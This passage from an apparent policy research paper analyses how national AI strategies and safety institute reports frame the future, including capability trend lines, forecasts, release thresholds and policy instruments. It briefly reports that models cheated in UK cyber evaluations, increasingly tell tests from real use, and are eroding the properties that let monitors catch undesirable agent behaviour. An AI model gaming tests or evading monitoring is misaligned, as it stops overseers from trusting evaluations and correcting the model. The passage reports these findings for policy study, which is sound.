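A strategy can also describe AI as a race without assuming a single future, because the winner is still unknown. The American advisers treat it as settled that there is a large prize and that one country will take most of it. Their critics can therefore accept that countries compete and still question these assumptions about the prize. The argument about early adopters had the same weakness, because it confused selling AI with using it.

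### Seventy-four strategies, or seventy-five

Anyone who wants to test these accounts on more than a few pairs will soon run short of documents. Faveri and Bhasin give the number of strategies that they coded from each year:

| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies | 3 | 5 | 18 | 9 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 5 |

These add up to 74, the total they report. The legend of one of their charts, however, gives 6 for 2025, and its figures add up to 75. The extra one may be a miscount or a regional strategy, such as the EU's of April 2025, which they kept separate from the national ones. Their list of countries has 93 with a published strategy and 32 with one in progress, while their text gives 95 and 30. Both pairs add up to 125, so two countries probably moved from one category to the other between drafts.

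This makes little difference to a finding such as 71 out of 74. It matters more for 2025, when a single document changes the result by 20 percentage points if there are five strategies and 17 if there are six. The account of the race depends on 2025 and 2026, but the collection has nothing from 2026, when Canada and the United States both published new texts.

Grouping the years helps, but not enough. The collection has 51 strategies from 2017 to 2022 and 23 from 2023 to 2025. Suppose a researcher found a proper set of alternative futures in three of the 74, two of them from the later group. The share would have risen from 2% to 9%, which looks like evidence that exploration grew. But if the three had fallen among the 74 documents at random, at least two would have landed in the later group about 23% of the time. All three would have landed there just under 3% of the time, and even that result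 would be fairly weak evidence, because the researcher would have been looking at several possible patterns.

The collection is also least complete for the early years. By the end of 2020, 49 countries had a strategy, but the collection has only 35 documents from that period, so at least 14 countries are missing. By the end of 2025 the gap was 21, so two-thirds of it dates from the early years, which are the baseline for measuring any change. Many of the missing texts are not in English, and there is no particular reason to think that their writers framed the future as the English-language ones did.

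### New governments and shorter texts

Even when two documents clearly differ, the reason may be that a new party won an election or a ministry chose a different kind of text, rather than that officials see the future differently. The table shows which pairs are free of these problems.

| Pair | Same leadership? | Same kind of text? | Change in the main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| US orders, 2019 and December 2025 | Yes, the same president after a gap | Yes | From keeping a lead to "dominance" |
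| US order, 2019, and Action Plan, 2025 | Yes, the same president after a gap | No | From keeping a lead to winning a race |
| UK, 2021 and 2025 | No, a different party | No, an outside adviser wrote the later one | From "superpower" to computing power and companies |
| China, 2017 and 2025 | Yes | Nearly, both from the State Council | From industry size to use |
| EU, 2018 and 2025 | No, a different Commission president | Nearly, both from the Commission | From ethical leadership to computing power |
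| Egypt, 2021 and 2025 | Yes | Yes | From areas of work to numbered targets |

The two American orders are probably the cleanest comparison for the account of the race, because Trump signed both and both are legal instructions to agencies. Their vocabulary still differs, so neither a change of president nor a new format can fully explain the shift. Michael Kratsios also advised Trump on technology in both terms, but AI itself had changed far more than the wording. Comparing the Action Plan with Biden's order instead would mostly show that voters had chosen a different president. The Action Plan itself boasts that Trump rescinded Biden's measures on his first day.

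If Clifford's plan is more exploratory than Britain's 2021 strategy, comparing the two cannot show whether the reason is ChatGPT, the change from a Conservative to a Labour government, or Clifford's habit, as an investor, of thinking in terms of bets. China and Egypt had no change of leader, and in both countries the content of the goals changed but the documents stayed normative. Two countries are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that new technology alone does not push governments towards exploration.

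Short legal texts create a further problem, because people drafting laws and orders rarely include forecasts, and include alternative futures even less often. They write "must" and "shall", and record their doubts in a background paper, if at all. When the White House follows a 28-page plan with four pages of recommendations to Congress, the share of exploratory passages is likely to fall even if officials are as uncertain as before. The 2019 order was also only six printed pages, so the United States has never been a good source of long, reflective strategies.

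Length alone can also mislead a researcher who codes framings as present or absent. Suppose that each page of an American document has a 3% chance of containing an exploratory passage, whatever the year. A 28-page document would then have a 57% chance of containing at least one, and a four-page document an 11% chance. The shorter document could look like a return to a single future even though only the length had changed.

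Faveri and Bhasin count only policy frameworks that deal exclusively with AI and cover a whole country. The March 2026 recommendations would therefore probably belong in their collection, with the same weight as a strategy many times longer. The September accord should be left out because companies made its commitments. The order that renamed AI technically meets both conditions, since it concerns only AI and applies across the federal government, but it contains almost nothing to code except the name.

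## The future in safety institute documents

Outside their national strategies, governments also write about the future of AI in safety institute documents. Institute staff test existing models, so most of what they publish describes the present. When they discuss the future, they usually use a trend line that shows how fast test results have improved. Somebody then has to decide whether the improvement will continue.

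### What the UK institute measured

The fullest example is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised two years of tests on more than 30 advanced models. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report aims to give a clear picture of what these systems "can and cannot currently do". The institute warns that the report "should not be read as a forecast".

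The table lists its headline trends. The last column paraphrases what the institute wrote about where each trend might go.

| Trend | Earlier result | Latest result | Statement about the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks completed | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 | None |
| Length of cyber tasks that models finish half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 | Length doubles about every eight months; no date for reaching any level |
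| Hour-long software tasks completed | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 | None |
| Open-ended biology questions | Below experts with PhDs, 2022 | Up to 60% above the experts' score, 2025 | AI agents should speed up research |
| Simplified tasks needed for a model to copy itself | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 | Future models may do this outside the laboratory |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later | Protecting every capable model will get harder |
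| Lag of open-source models behind closed ones | Shrank for 18 months to January 2025 | Four to eight months | Uncertain |

On this reading, the institute followed its warning in its figures but not in all of the surrounding text. It expects AI agents to accelerate research, and it thinks future gains in AI's ability to change people's political views will come more from specialised training than from larger models. Both are forecasts, though neither has a date or a probability. The comment on open-source models is closer to exploration, because the institute names factors that could change the gap, such as the cost of training and whether developers keep releasing their models.

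The boldest passage is about artificial general intelligence, which the institute defines as AI that matches or surpasses people across most cognitive tasks. The institute says it is "plausible" that the trend "may" lead to such AI in the coming years. Because this sentence has two hedges and no fixed date, it could hardly turn out to be wrong.

Most of these trends could not continue much further, because no model can score more than 100%. Experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a score 60% higher than theirs is about 61%, and the curve has to flatten even if models keep improving. Task length has no such limit, which makes it the natural candidate for a trend line.

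### From a doubling time to "the time is now"

UK AISI revised the eight-month figure in May 2026 and explained its calculation in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It used the same kind of measure as METR, but for cyber tasks and at a success rate of 80%. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 16 minutes. The institute calculated the doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the best models at each date.

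In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did far better than either figure implied. The Trends Report had called eight months an upper bound, so the lower estimate doesn't contradict it, but a reader who planned around eight months would have badly underestimated progress. Starting from 16-minute tasks, a doubling time of eight months gives three doublings in two years and tasks of about two hours, while 4.7 months gives about five doublings and tasks of about nine hours.

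The staff write that their curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and that it cannot show when AI will reach any particular level. In the same post they tell British organisations to expect risks "in the coming months" and that "the time to invest in strong security baselines is now". A critic could say that this advice depends on the forecast they decline to make.

The advice rests on a much weaker assumption, however. Mythos Preview already finished all six of the longest tasks every time, so a firm has to believe only that attackers will get models like today's. The institute's own figures support this. In a July 2026 post listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, staff found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, did as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most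 of 2025. Assuming that it will stay under a year or so is still a forecast, but a far safer one than extending the curve to 2030.

A more immediate problem with the curve is that too few of the test tasks are long. The longest takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, so the suite can hardly distinguish a model that can manage 12-hour tasks from one that can manage 50-hour tasks. To keep results comparable, the staff also cap each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Without the cap, models succeed so often that nobody can calculate how long a task they can manage. In July 2026 the institute also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Even statements about what AI can do today therefore depend on how the testers set up the test.

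### A projection and its check

UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* promised regular editions of the report. The institute had announced no second edition by late October 2026, and in early December its website still linked to the first. In the same post, the institute writes that trends are not guaranteed to continue, but "we must take seriously the possibility that they will". A fully exploratory text would have taken the possibility of a slowdown equally seriously and discussed which preparations would then be wasted.

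Between editions, the institute has published updates on single subjects, and one of them comes closer to a scored prediction than most of the forecasts that governments quote. In May 2026 the institute argued that people's means of overseeing AI systems were likely to erode without effective intervention. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) compared this prediction with the institute's tests of new models. It found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent doing something undesirable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

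The May statement included an outcome, a word of confidence and a way to check it, so the only usual element of a prediction it lacked was a date. It was also conditional, so if oversight had held up, the institute could have credited the intervention. The institute published no number for what it had "anticipated", so outsiders can tell that it was surprised but not by how much.

### How an international report handles doubt

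Governments at the Bletchley summit also asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The UK institute supplied part of the secretariat, but the writers controlled the content.

Safety institute documents describe how capable AI will be by 2030 in three ways. They reproduce the OECD's four trajectories, from a stall to an acceleration, and call all four plausible. They also project that, if the current rate of progress continues, AI systems will complete software tasks by 2030 that take engineers several days. Finally, they quote probabilities from a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which experts saw a 50% chance that AI would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level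 problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2030. This forecast has all four marks of a prediction, which is rare in government-backed texts about AI. It also looks cautious after a year in which AI systems proved long-standing open conjectures.

Each trajectory comes with a historical parallel. The speed of passenger aircraft stalled at about 500 knots, the discovery of antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, computer chips kept doubling in power for five decades, and DNA sequencing accelerated. The parallels help a minister imagine each future, but they don't show which is likely, because each was chosen for how it ended.

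Elsewhere, words such as "plausible", "likely" and "expected" indicate confidence. Bengio and colleagues see little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely, but they also write that current trends are consistent with continued improvement and that most experts expect it. Most readers will conclude that a stall is the least likely of the four trajectories, and it would have been clearer to say so, even roughly.

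When safety institute documents do give probabilities, readers can see how much experts disagree. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among generalists with a strong forecasting record. A minister who reads only that "experts disagree" could imagine a far wider split. Both groups think the acceleration probably won't happen but is far too likely to ignore.

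Numerical forecasts can still leave their assumptions unstated. One document's summary says the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, while its main text says it could grow roughly 3,000-fold. Both figures fit fivefold annual growth, over three years (5³ = 125) and five years (5⁵ = 3,125), so they probably start from different years.

### Acting before the evidence is in

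Bengio and colleagues organise their whole assessment around what they call the "evidence dilemma":

1. AI systems change quickly, and evidence about their effects arrives slowly.
2. A government that acts before the evidence arrives may entrench measures that don't work.
3. A government that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.
4. So there is no safe moment to act.

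How serious the dilemma is depends on what the government could undo. Officials can drop a duty to report incidents after two years with little loss, so the second premise has little force against it. A new licensing agency, with its own staff and law, is much harder to abolish. Some harms are also easier to reverse than others. A bank can often refund a customer tricked by a cloned voice, but nobody can undo the release of an engineered virus. The dilemma is most serious when both the measure and the harm are permanent, and many of the choices ministries face are milder.

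The paper states that it makes no specific policy recommendations, but it calls planning across several scenarios "essential" and tells regulators to consider rules that can adapt to a change in the pace of progress. These sentences can be read as normative, though they prescribe how to make policy and leave its content open.

### New names in 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report*. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the White House told agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence".

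Observers disagreed about how much changed when the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation, while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statements support both readings. MeriTalk quotes him promising that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards" and also that AI systems would remain secure.

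NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, lists the centre's current tasks on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Staff are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" limits them to the present more strictly than anything in the British texts, because nobody can demonstrate a risk from a model that does not exist. The future appears as a goal, with staff expected to help ensure American dominance of international standards and guard against foreign regulation that they consider burdensome.

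The second renaming seems to have changed little besides the vocabulary. The first two tasks are almost word for word the ones that SSTI reported in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". In November 2026 the centre asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much an AI system improves what its users can do, so the draft is again about measuring existing systems.

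The officials who test AI may also move closer to those who set the goals. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a news report that three senior CAISSI officials would report to Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director. Kratsios co-signed the Action Plan, whose goal is to win a race.

Renaming the British institute had no visible effect on how it wrote about the future. In August 2024, under the old name, it planned to sketch safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting) for "more advanced models than exist today". It also paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about their conflicting predictions. After the renaming, it published the trend lines and the projection about oversight, and kept a chapter on losing control of AI. If anything, it now writes about the future more. The American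 change came with a new president, so nobody can separate the effect of the name from that of the election.

Britain's institute has also become more willing to say what should happen. It long described its work mainly as research, though its home page also states the aim "to affect how AI is developed" (UK AISI). In October 2026, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices that developers most urgently need, because progress had outpaced several of the old ones. The institute said it was not seeking to impose requirements, and its advice carries no deadline or penalty, but the advice is still normative. The institute justified it by what had already happened, without any forecast.

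Measurement also dominates the institutes' shared work. The UK and US institutes jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The institutes' network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "future". Two Asian texts cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) fit this pattern less well. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance calls its test suite ForesightSafety Bench, although a benchmark can test only models that exist. The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 sets priorities for safety research, so it concerns what researchers ought to find out. Names and titles are weak evidence, and a careful comparison would need to code the research agendas of the Japanese, Korean and Singaporean institutes passage by passage.

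### If a model can do X

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers an action agreed in advance. Companies write most of these thresholds. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, setting out how they would manage risks as their models improved. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, singles out thresholds and "if-then" commitments as practical ways to reduce severe failures. The UK institute's part is mainly to test whether models have reached the companies' own thresholds.

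An invented example of an if-then commitment is: "If a model has an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take an expert 40 hours, its developer will release it only to vetted users." This combines exploration of a single condition with a goal, which is to keep such a tool away from attackers. It is not a prediction, because the commitment would hold even if no model ever reached that level.

The form goes some way towards resolving the evidence dilemma, because people can debate the response while there is time and the developer acts only when the evidence arrives. But whoever prepares the response has to estimate when it will be needed. The 40-hour threshold is 150 times Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, or just over seven doublings. If each doubling takes eight months, a model would reach the threshold in almost five years. If each takes 4.7 months, it would do so in less than three. A government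 that starts now and needs four years to build a reliable vetting system would finish most of a year early on the slower estimate and more than a year late on the faster one.

Tests can also fail to show that the "if" condition has been met. The UK suite has no task longer than 12 hours, so it could not show that a model had passed 40 hours. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. In 2025 several companies therefore acted on a weaker condition, adding safeguards because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices develop biological weapons. This condition triggers the response much earlier than one that requires evidence of the ability, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

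On this reading, a threshold is a normative framing, because the "if" clause is not a prediction and the rest of the sentence is a promise. The rule for "will" gives the same result, since the sentence would no longer be a commitment if a foreign economist said it.

A framework that sets a different response for each of several levels counts as exploratory as a whole, even though every sentence in it is a promise, because it prepares for several outcomes where a single threshold prepares for one. Thresholds commit nobody to a particular future, unlike "we will lead in AI by 2030", and they work whether progress stalls or accelerates. They are also what an exploratory exercise should produce, since the Government Office for Science tells departments to look for measurements that would show which future is approaching.

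A threshold should still get a label even though the goal behind it never ends. No official could declare that attackers have been kept away for good, so by the earlier test the goal looks like a principle, which would get no label. But the promised action is specific, and an auditor can check whether the developer restricted the release of each model that passes the threshold. If Y is something like "take appropriate measures", no auditor could check it, and the framework should get no label.

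Coders would do better to keep the three labels and record in a separate column whether a statement depends on a condition. A fourth category for thresholds would overlap with the others, because any goal or forecast can have a condition attached. A dated leadership goal and a release threshold would then share a label but differ in the extra column, where any ordinary strategy goal that a government has tied to events would also be recorded as conditional.

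## Framing and the choice of policy instruments

National strategies seldom tie a measure to a particular future in advance, as a release threshold does. They usually open with what AI will or should bring and then list measures, leaving readers to guess whether the opening influenced the list. To check, a researcher needs a way to sort the measures, a prediction of which measures go with which framing, and a set of strategies that differ enough in both framing and measures.

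### Four things a government can draw on

The political scientist Christopher Hood sorted policy instruments by the resource a government uses when it acts. IPPA's *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a short guide for students of public policy, describes his four resources: nodality, authority, treasure and organisation. "Nodality" means being at the centre of social and information networks, so "information" is a fair translation. According to Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!*, an overview of how governments choose instruments, governments can use each resource to find things out as well as to change them. The examples in the table are illustrations.

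| Resource | What the government has | Used to change something | Used to find something out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A central place in networks | Advise employers on using AI | Ask firms how many tasks they have automated |
| Authority | Power to command or forbid | Ban face recognition in schools | Require developers to report incidents |
| Money | Funds and other things to exchange | Pay for doctoral places | Pay researchers to survey employers |
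| Organisation | Staff, skills, land, buildings, equipment | Run a public computing centre | Run a laboratory that tests models |

The scheme ignores what happens inside government, which IPPA notes is a radical simplification. Most measures also use more than one resource. A safety institute, for example, needs staff and a budget but works mainly by publishing its findings.

Some laws do not depend on authority. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and has no penalties for companies. A sensible rule is to classify a measure by the resource it most needs, which for the Japanese act is probably information.

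### Which measures should go with which framing

**Strategies that forecast the future can be expected to favour funding and training**, because a ministry can use a forecast to set a budget. If officials expect employers to need 12,000 more AI engineers over the next four years, and a master's course produces 60 graduates a year, 50 courses would meet the need, and the finance ministry can work out what they cost. This reasoning is weaker for forecasts of harm. A government that expects voice-cloning fraud to double has much more reason to change the law than to offer research grants.

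**Exploration should go with monitoring, sandboxes and reviewable rules.** These instruments let officials learn early and change course. In a regulatory sandbox, for example, companies try out a product under supervision before they release it widely. The OECD's *Steering AI's future* (2025) recommends foresight and real-time monitoring as part of "strategic intelligence", and sandboxes as part of agile governance. It doesn't show that governments which explore more also regulate more flexibly.

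Flexible rules can also discourage long-term investment. A hospital may not buy a diagnostic system that it expects to use for ten years if the rules could change after two. A government that takes uncertainty seriously could therefore prefer a broad law that it does not plan to change. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI governance, describes the EU's AI Act as an attempt at future-proof regulation. The EU has since revised the timetable for several of the act's obligations on high-risk systems. Legislators can amend any law, so a coder should classify a rule as reviewable only if its text sets a date or condition for review.

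**Goals should go with industrial policy and law.** Industrial policy is state support for chosen industries, and like law it can bring about what companies would not do by themselves. The link with industrial policy is stronger because laws often enforce principles instead. For example, the EU prohibits certain uses of AI regardless of what its industry looks like in 2030. Countries can also pursue goals without binding laws. Singapore aims to have 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028 and has committed S$1 billion to AI over five years, but its governance tools for AI are not binding.

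Research funding could appear under all three framings, because officials can fund research when they forecast a large market, want to be ready for several futures or have decided to lead. Monitoring and review clauses are much more closely tied to one framing, so they would make a better test.

### Four approaches from climate policy

Researchers on climate policy have worked out similar links in more detail. *Four approaches to anticipatory climate governance* (Muiderman, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reviews 144 articles about governing with the future in mind. It compares how the writers in each body of work pictured the future, what they thought people should do now, and what they ultimately wanted to achieve, and sorts their views into four groups. The last column of the table is an interpretation.

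| Approach | View of the future | Action in the present | Aim | Nearest framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable futures | Partly knowable, so experts can estimate probabilities | Formal planning and strategy | Reduce risk | Predictive |
| Plausible futures | Several paths that nobody can rank by likelihood | Build capacity across society to respond | Navigate uncertainty | Exploratory |
| Pluralistic futures | Different groups imagine different worlds | Mobilise people to create new paths | Create alternatives together | Normative, in part |
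| Performative futures | Every claim about the future affects the present | Examine whom the claim favours | Expose its political effects | None |

The pluralistic approach fits the normative framing poorly. People who work with pluralistic futures want citizens, companies and others to imagine a desirable future together, whereas most AI strategies contain goals set by a ministry. The targets with deadlines that China set in 2017 fit better with formal planning, in the first row. That row therefore includes both forecasts and official targets, so a researcher who used the four approaches to code AI strategies would merge two framings that must be kept separate to test the hypothesis.

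The review also covers what scholars recommend, not what governments do. A scholar may argue that an uncertain future calls for building capacity, but this doesn't show that ministries reason the same way. Muiderman and colleagues call the four approaches ideal types and expect real cases to cross the boundaries between them.

They also found that the same tool can serve different approaches. For example, one team of planners can write four scenarios and estimate how likely each one is. Another can use the same scenarios to test whether a flood plan would work in all of them, and a third can ask farmers which one they would like to live in and how to get there.

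### Twenty strategies, eight methods and ten instruments

Azin and Zandhessami's study comes closest to a direct test for AI. They took strategies from the OECD's database, together with action plans and budget documents, and recorded twelve kinds of objective, eight foresight methods and ten instruments. They then scored how closely each strategy connected each pair. A pair scored 0 if the strategy lacked either part, 1 if both appeared without any connection, 2 if the text implied a connection and 3 if it spelled out how they worked together. Two coders worked independently, with kappas of 0.78 and 0.72.

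Expert panels were the most common method, appearing in 80% of strategies. Horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change, was next at 65%, followed by scenarios (55%), technology roadmapping (45%), trend extrapolation (40%) and participatory workshops (35%). Delphi studies, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, appeared in 25%, and cross-impact analysis, which examines how one event would change the chances of others, in 20%. The policy instruments were spread more evenly than these methods. The resources in the table are an interpretation using Hood's scheme.

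| Instrument | Share of strategies | Main resource |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | 95% | Money |
| Skills programmes | 85% | Money, organisation |
| Regulatory frameworks | 75% | Authority |
| New institutions | 70% | Organisation |
| Networks and coordination | 65% | Information |
| Standards | 60% | Information |
| Direct investment in AI companies | 55% | Money |
| International agreements | 55% | Authority |
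| Demonstration projects | 50% | Organisation |
| Tax incentives | 40% | Money |

The ten instruments in the description of the method do not include direct investment. They do include public procurement, but the results have no figure for it.

Azin and Zandhessami found a particularly strong connection between roadmapping and funding, but only a limited one between participatory methods and regulation. They also found that strategies linked economic goals only weakly to long-term methods such as scenarios. At first sight, these findings support the idea that how a government thinks about the future is related to the instruments it chooses.

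However, a roadmap starts with a technical goal and sets out the steps towards it, so on this reading it goes with the normative framing. The result would then link funding to goals, instead of showing the expected link to forecasts.

The scores may also depend on how common each method and instrument is. Of the 20 strategies, 19 fund research and 9 use roadmapping, so at least 8 must do both. Workshops appear in 7 and regulation in 15, so about 5 strategies would have both by chance. If a pair's average counts strategies without both as zeros, workshops and regulation will tend to score lower than roadmapping and research funding. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because expert panels appear alongside research funding even more often than roadmapping does, yet roadmapping is the method that stands out.

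### What the study can't show

Azin and Zandhessami describe their sample as covering 2017 to 2025 and say they took the latest version of each strategy in January 2025, but the latest date in their list is September 2021. They list Canada's strategy of 2017, Sweden's of 2018 and those of Spain and Italy from 2020, although Faveri and Bhasin cite a Canadian update from 2022 and strategies from 2024 for the other three. If the list is right, nothing in the sample was written after ChatGPT appeared, and the "third wave" of 2021 to 2025 consists of three documents from 2021.

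The coders counted a foresight method even when the document only used it implicitly. This probably explains the high figure for scenarios. A strategy that mentions a few things AI might do could count as using scenarios, even if it describes no alternative futures and nobody ran a scenario exercise. By the same rule, an ordinary growth forecast could count as trend extrapolation. State-directed countries relied more on implicit methods, so the labels for China and the United Arab Emirates probably depend more on the coders' interpretation than those for Finland.

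Even perfect coding of methods would not show how a strategy frames the future, for the reason given in the 2020 review. The ten instruments also include no separate category for monitoring, sandboxes or review clauses. The discussion mentions sandboxes as instruments that connect support for innovation with ethical rules, but the study does not count them. Its counts therefore leave out the measures that would show most about exploration.

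The paper is inconsistent about the connection between participatory methods and ethical goals, which is weaker in the methods section and stronger in the results section. Three of the percentages for the strongest links (78%, 72% and 68%) are impossible for a group of 20, where each member accounts for five percentage points. They may refer to smaller groups, but the paper doesn't specify which.

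Azin and Zandhessami also report that countries more ready for AI connect their measures more closely to their goals, with a correlation of 0.54. With 20 countries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.79, so the link could be weak or strong. They say the correlation is strongest among middle-income countries, but by the World Bank's categories the sample has only three of these (Brazil, China and India), and a correlation between three points is almost meaningless.

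### Seventy-one out of 74

Of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded, 71 support national AI research. With so little variation, research funding is a poor test of whether framing explains the choice of policy instruments, even with a larger sample.

Suppose that support means funding, and that half of the strategies, 37, are exploratory. The largest possible difference arises when all three strategies without funding fall in the same half:

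| | Fund research | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 34 | 3 | 37 |
| Other | 37 | 0 | 37 |
| Total | 71 | 3 | 74 |

Statisticians measure the link between two yes-or-no features with phi, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no link. Its size here is the difference between the diagonal products divided by the square root of the product of the four totals:

(3 × 37 − 34 × 0) / √(37 × 37 × 71 × 3) = 111 / 540 ≈ 0.21

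No arrangement of these totals gives a stronger link between framing and research funding than one in which all three strategies without funding fall in the exploratory half. If the three were placed at random, the chance of this would be 37/74 × 36/73 × 35/72, or about 0.12. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05, so a study of all 74 strategies would not find a statistically significant link even in this case.

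The ceiling on phi assumes that strategies split evenly between exploratory and non-exploratory. If only 15 were exploratory and these included all three strategies without funding, phi would reach 0.41 and the probability of this pattern arising by chance would fall to 0.7%. But the finding would then depend on the coding of three documents.

Regulation is a better candidate, because fewer than 30 of the 74 strategies focus on it. If 28 did, with 18 in the exploratory half and 10 in the other, phi would be 0.22. That is about the maximum possible for funding, but here a split at least that uneven in the expected direction would occur by chance just under 5% of the time. A policy adviser would also care about the difference between 49% of the exploratory half and 27% of the other.

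The share of strategies that include regulation depends heavily on the definition. Azin and Zandhessami found regulatory frameworks in 75% of the strategies they studied, while Faveri and Bhasin's code, which requires a *focus* on legislation and regulation, applies to at most 39% of theirs. A strategy that promises to "consider appropriate rules" might meet the first definition but not the second. The two studies also used different samples. Researchers would do better to measure amounts, such as the share of new money that goes to training or the number of rules with a review date, because two governments that both fund research can differ tenfold in how much they spend.

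### Open discussions, conventional plans

If framing shapes the choice of measures, governments that discuss many futures should end up with different measures from those that discuss one. In *Is anticipatory governance opening up or closing down future possibilities?* (2023), Muiderman, Vervoort and colleagues examined this for climate policy in West Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Central America. They surveyed foresight work in 21 countries and studied twelve exercises closely, three in each region. They held 41 interviews and six group discussions with policymakers, researchers and members of civil society.

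Many of the exercises opened up discussion of deep uncertainty and competing worldviews, but in the end most informed conventional, linear planning. *The Anticipatory Governance of Sustainable Futures* (Muiderman, 2022), the doctoral thesis that includes the study, describes how this happened in particular countries.

In Burkina Faso, CCAFS, a research programme on climate and food security, ran workshops using several plausible scenarios to help officials revise the country's rural development policy. The officials appreciated the workshops but saw them as technical help with reducing risk. The policy document includes two quantitative scenarios from a separate exercise by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, but does not openly report the workshops' scenarios. One interviewee explained that crediting the workshops in the text was "not the right jargon".

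For the Bangladesh Delta Plan, Dutch consultants wrote four narratives of the country's future, intended only for testing policies. A second team proposed checking and extending them with computer models, but the consultants opposed this. The government's planners turned two of the narratives into economic scenarios that ministers could easily grasp, and the original narratives went into an annex.

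These cases suggest why exploration often disappears before officials choose policy measures. Officials need text that fits the format of a plan and an argument that sounds objective to their superiors and donors. In West Africa, some people regarded participatory scenarios as a second-best option for countries without the capacity to run simulations. Muiderman (2022) adds in *Approaches to anticipatory governance in West Africa* that many participatory exercises there were used mainly to pass on expert knowledge or discuss ways to adapt, and seldom let participants decide which futures to consider.

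Foreign funding may strengthen the tendency of scenario exercises to fit existing policy without being its cause. International organisations and donor governments paid for most of the exercises, but India's planning commission ran its own with Indian research institutes for the country's twelfth five-year plan, and it also produced two scenarios that fitted existing policy.

Bangladesh and Costa Rica are exceptions. Planners in Bangladesh used scenarios to test the country's seventh five-year plan. They were uncomfortable with the uncertainty at first, but they changed parts of the plan on infrastructure and education to make it more flexible. Costa Rica began with computer models of thousands of combinations of climate, energy, land and water. Its government then ran participatory exercises, one with 350 people, to look for larger cuts in emissions than the models had shown to be possible.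 It also committed to repeating the discussion every five years, which is close to the reviewable rules that exploration ought to lead to.

Muiderman and colleagues report that Central American exercises departed from the pattern more often than those elsewhere. They first chose the countries with the lowest GDP in each region, then added Costa Rica because its approach differed, so part of the regional difference comes from how they picked the cases. Four of the seven researchers also worked for CCAFS, which ran several of the exercises. This gave them unusual access and may have biased them, although bias towards their employer is unlikely to explain their finding that officials had set the scenarios aside.

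This pattern comes from climate policy in countries poorer than most of those with early AI strategies, so it may not carry over to AI. If it does, a researcher who reads only the published strategy will often find forecasts and goals even where officials spent months discussing alternatives. The link between exploration and flexible measures would then look weak both because officials dropped the alternatives before choosing the measures and because they left them out of the text.

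### What else could produce the link

Rich countries can afford both foresight units and regulators, so framing and instruments could be correlated even if neither affected the other. In the invented example below, exploratory strategies are as likely as others to include regulation within each income group.

| | Exploratory strategies with regulation | Other strategies with regulation |
|---|---|---|
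| 30 rich countries | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| 30 poorer countries | 1 of 5 (20%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| All 60 countries | 13 of 25 (52%) | 11 of 35 (31%) |

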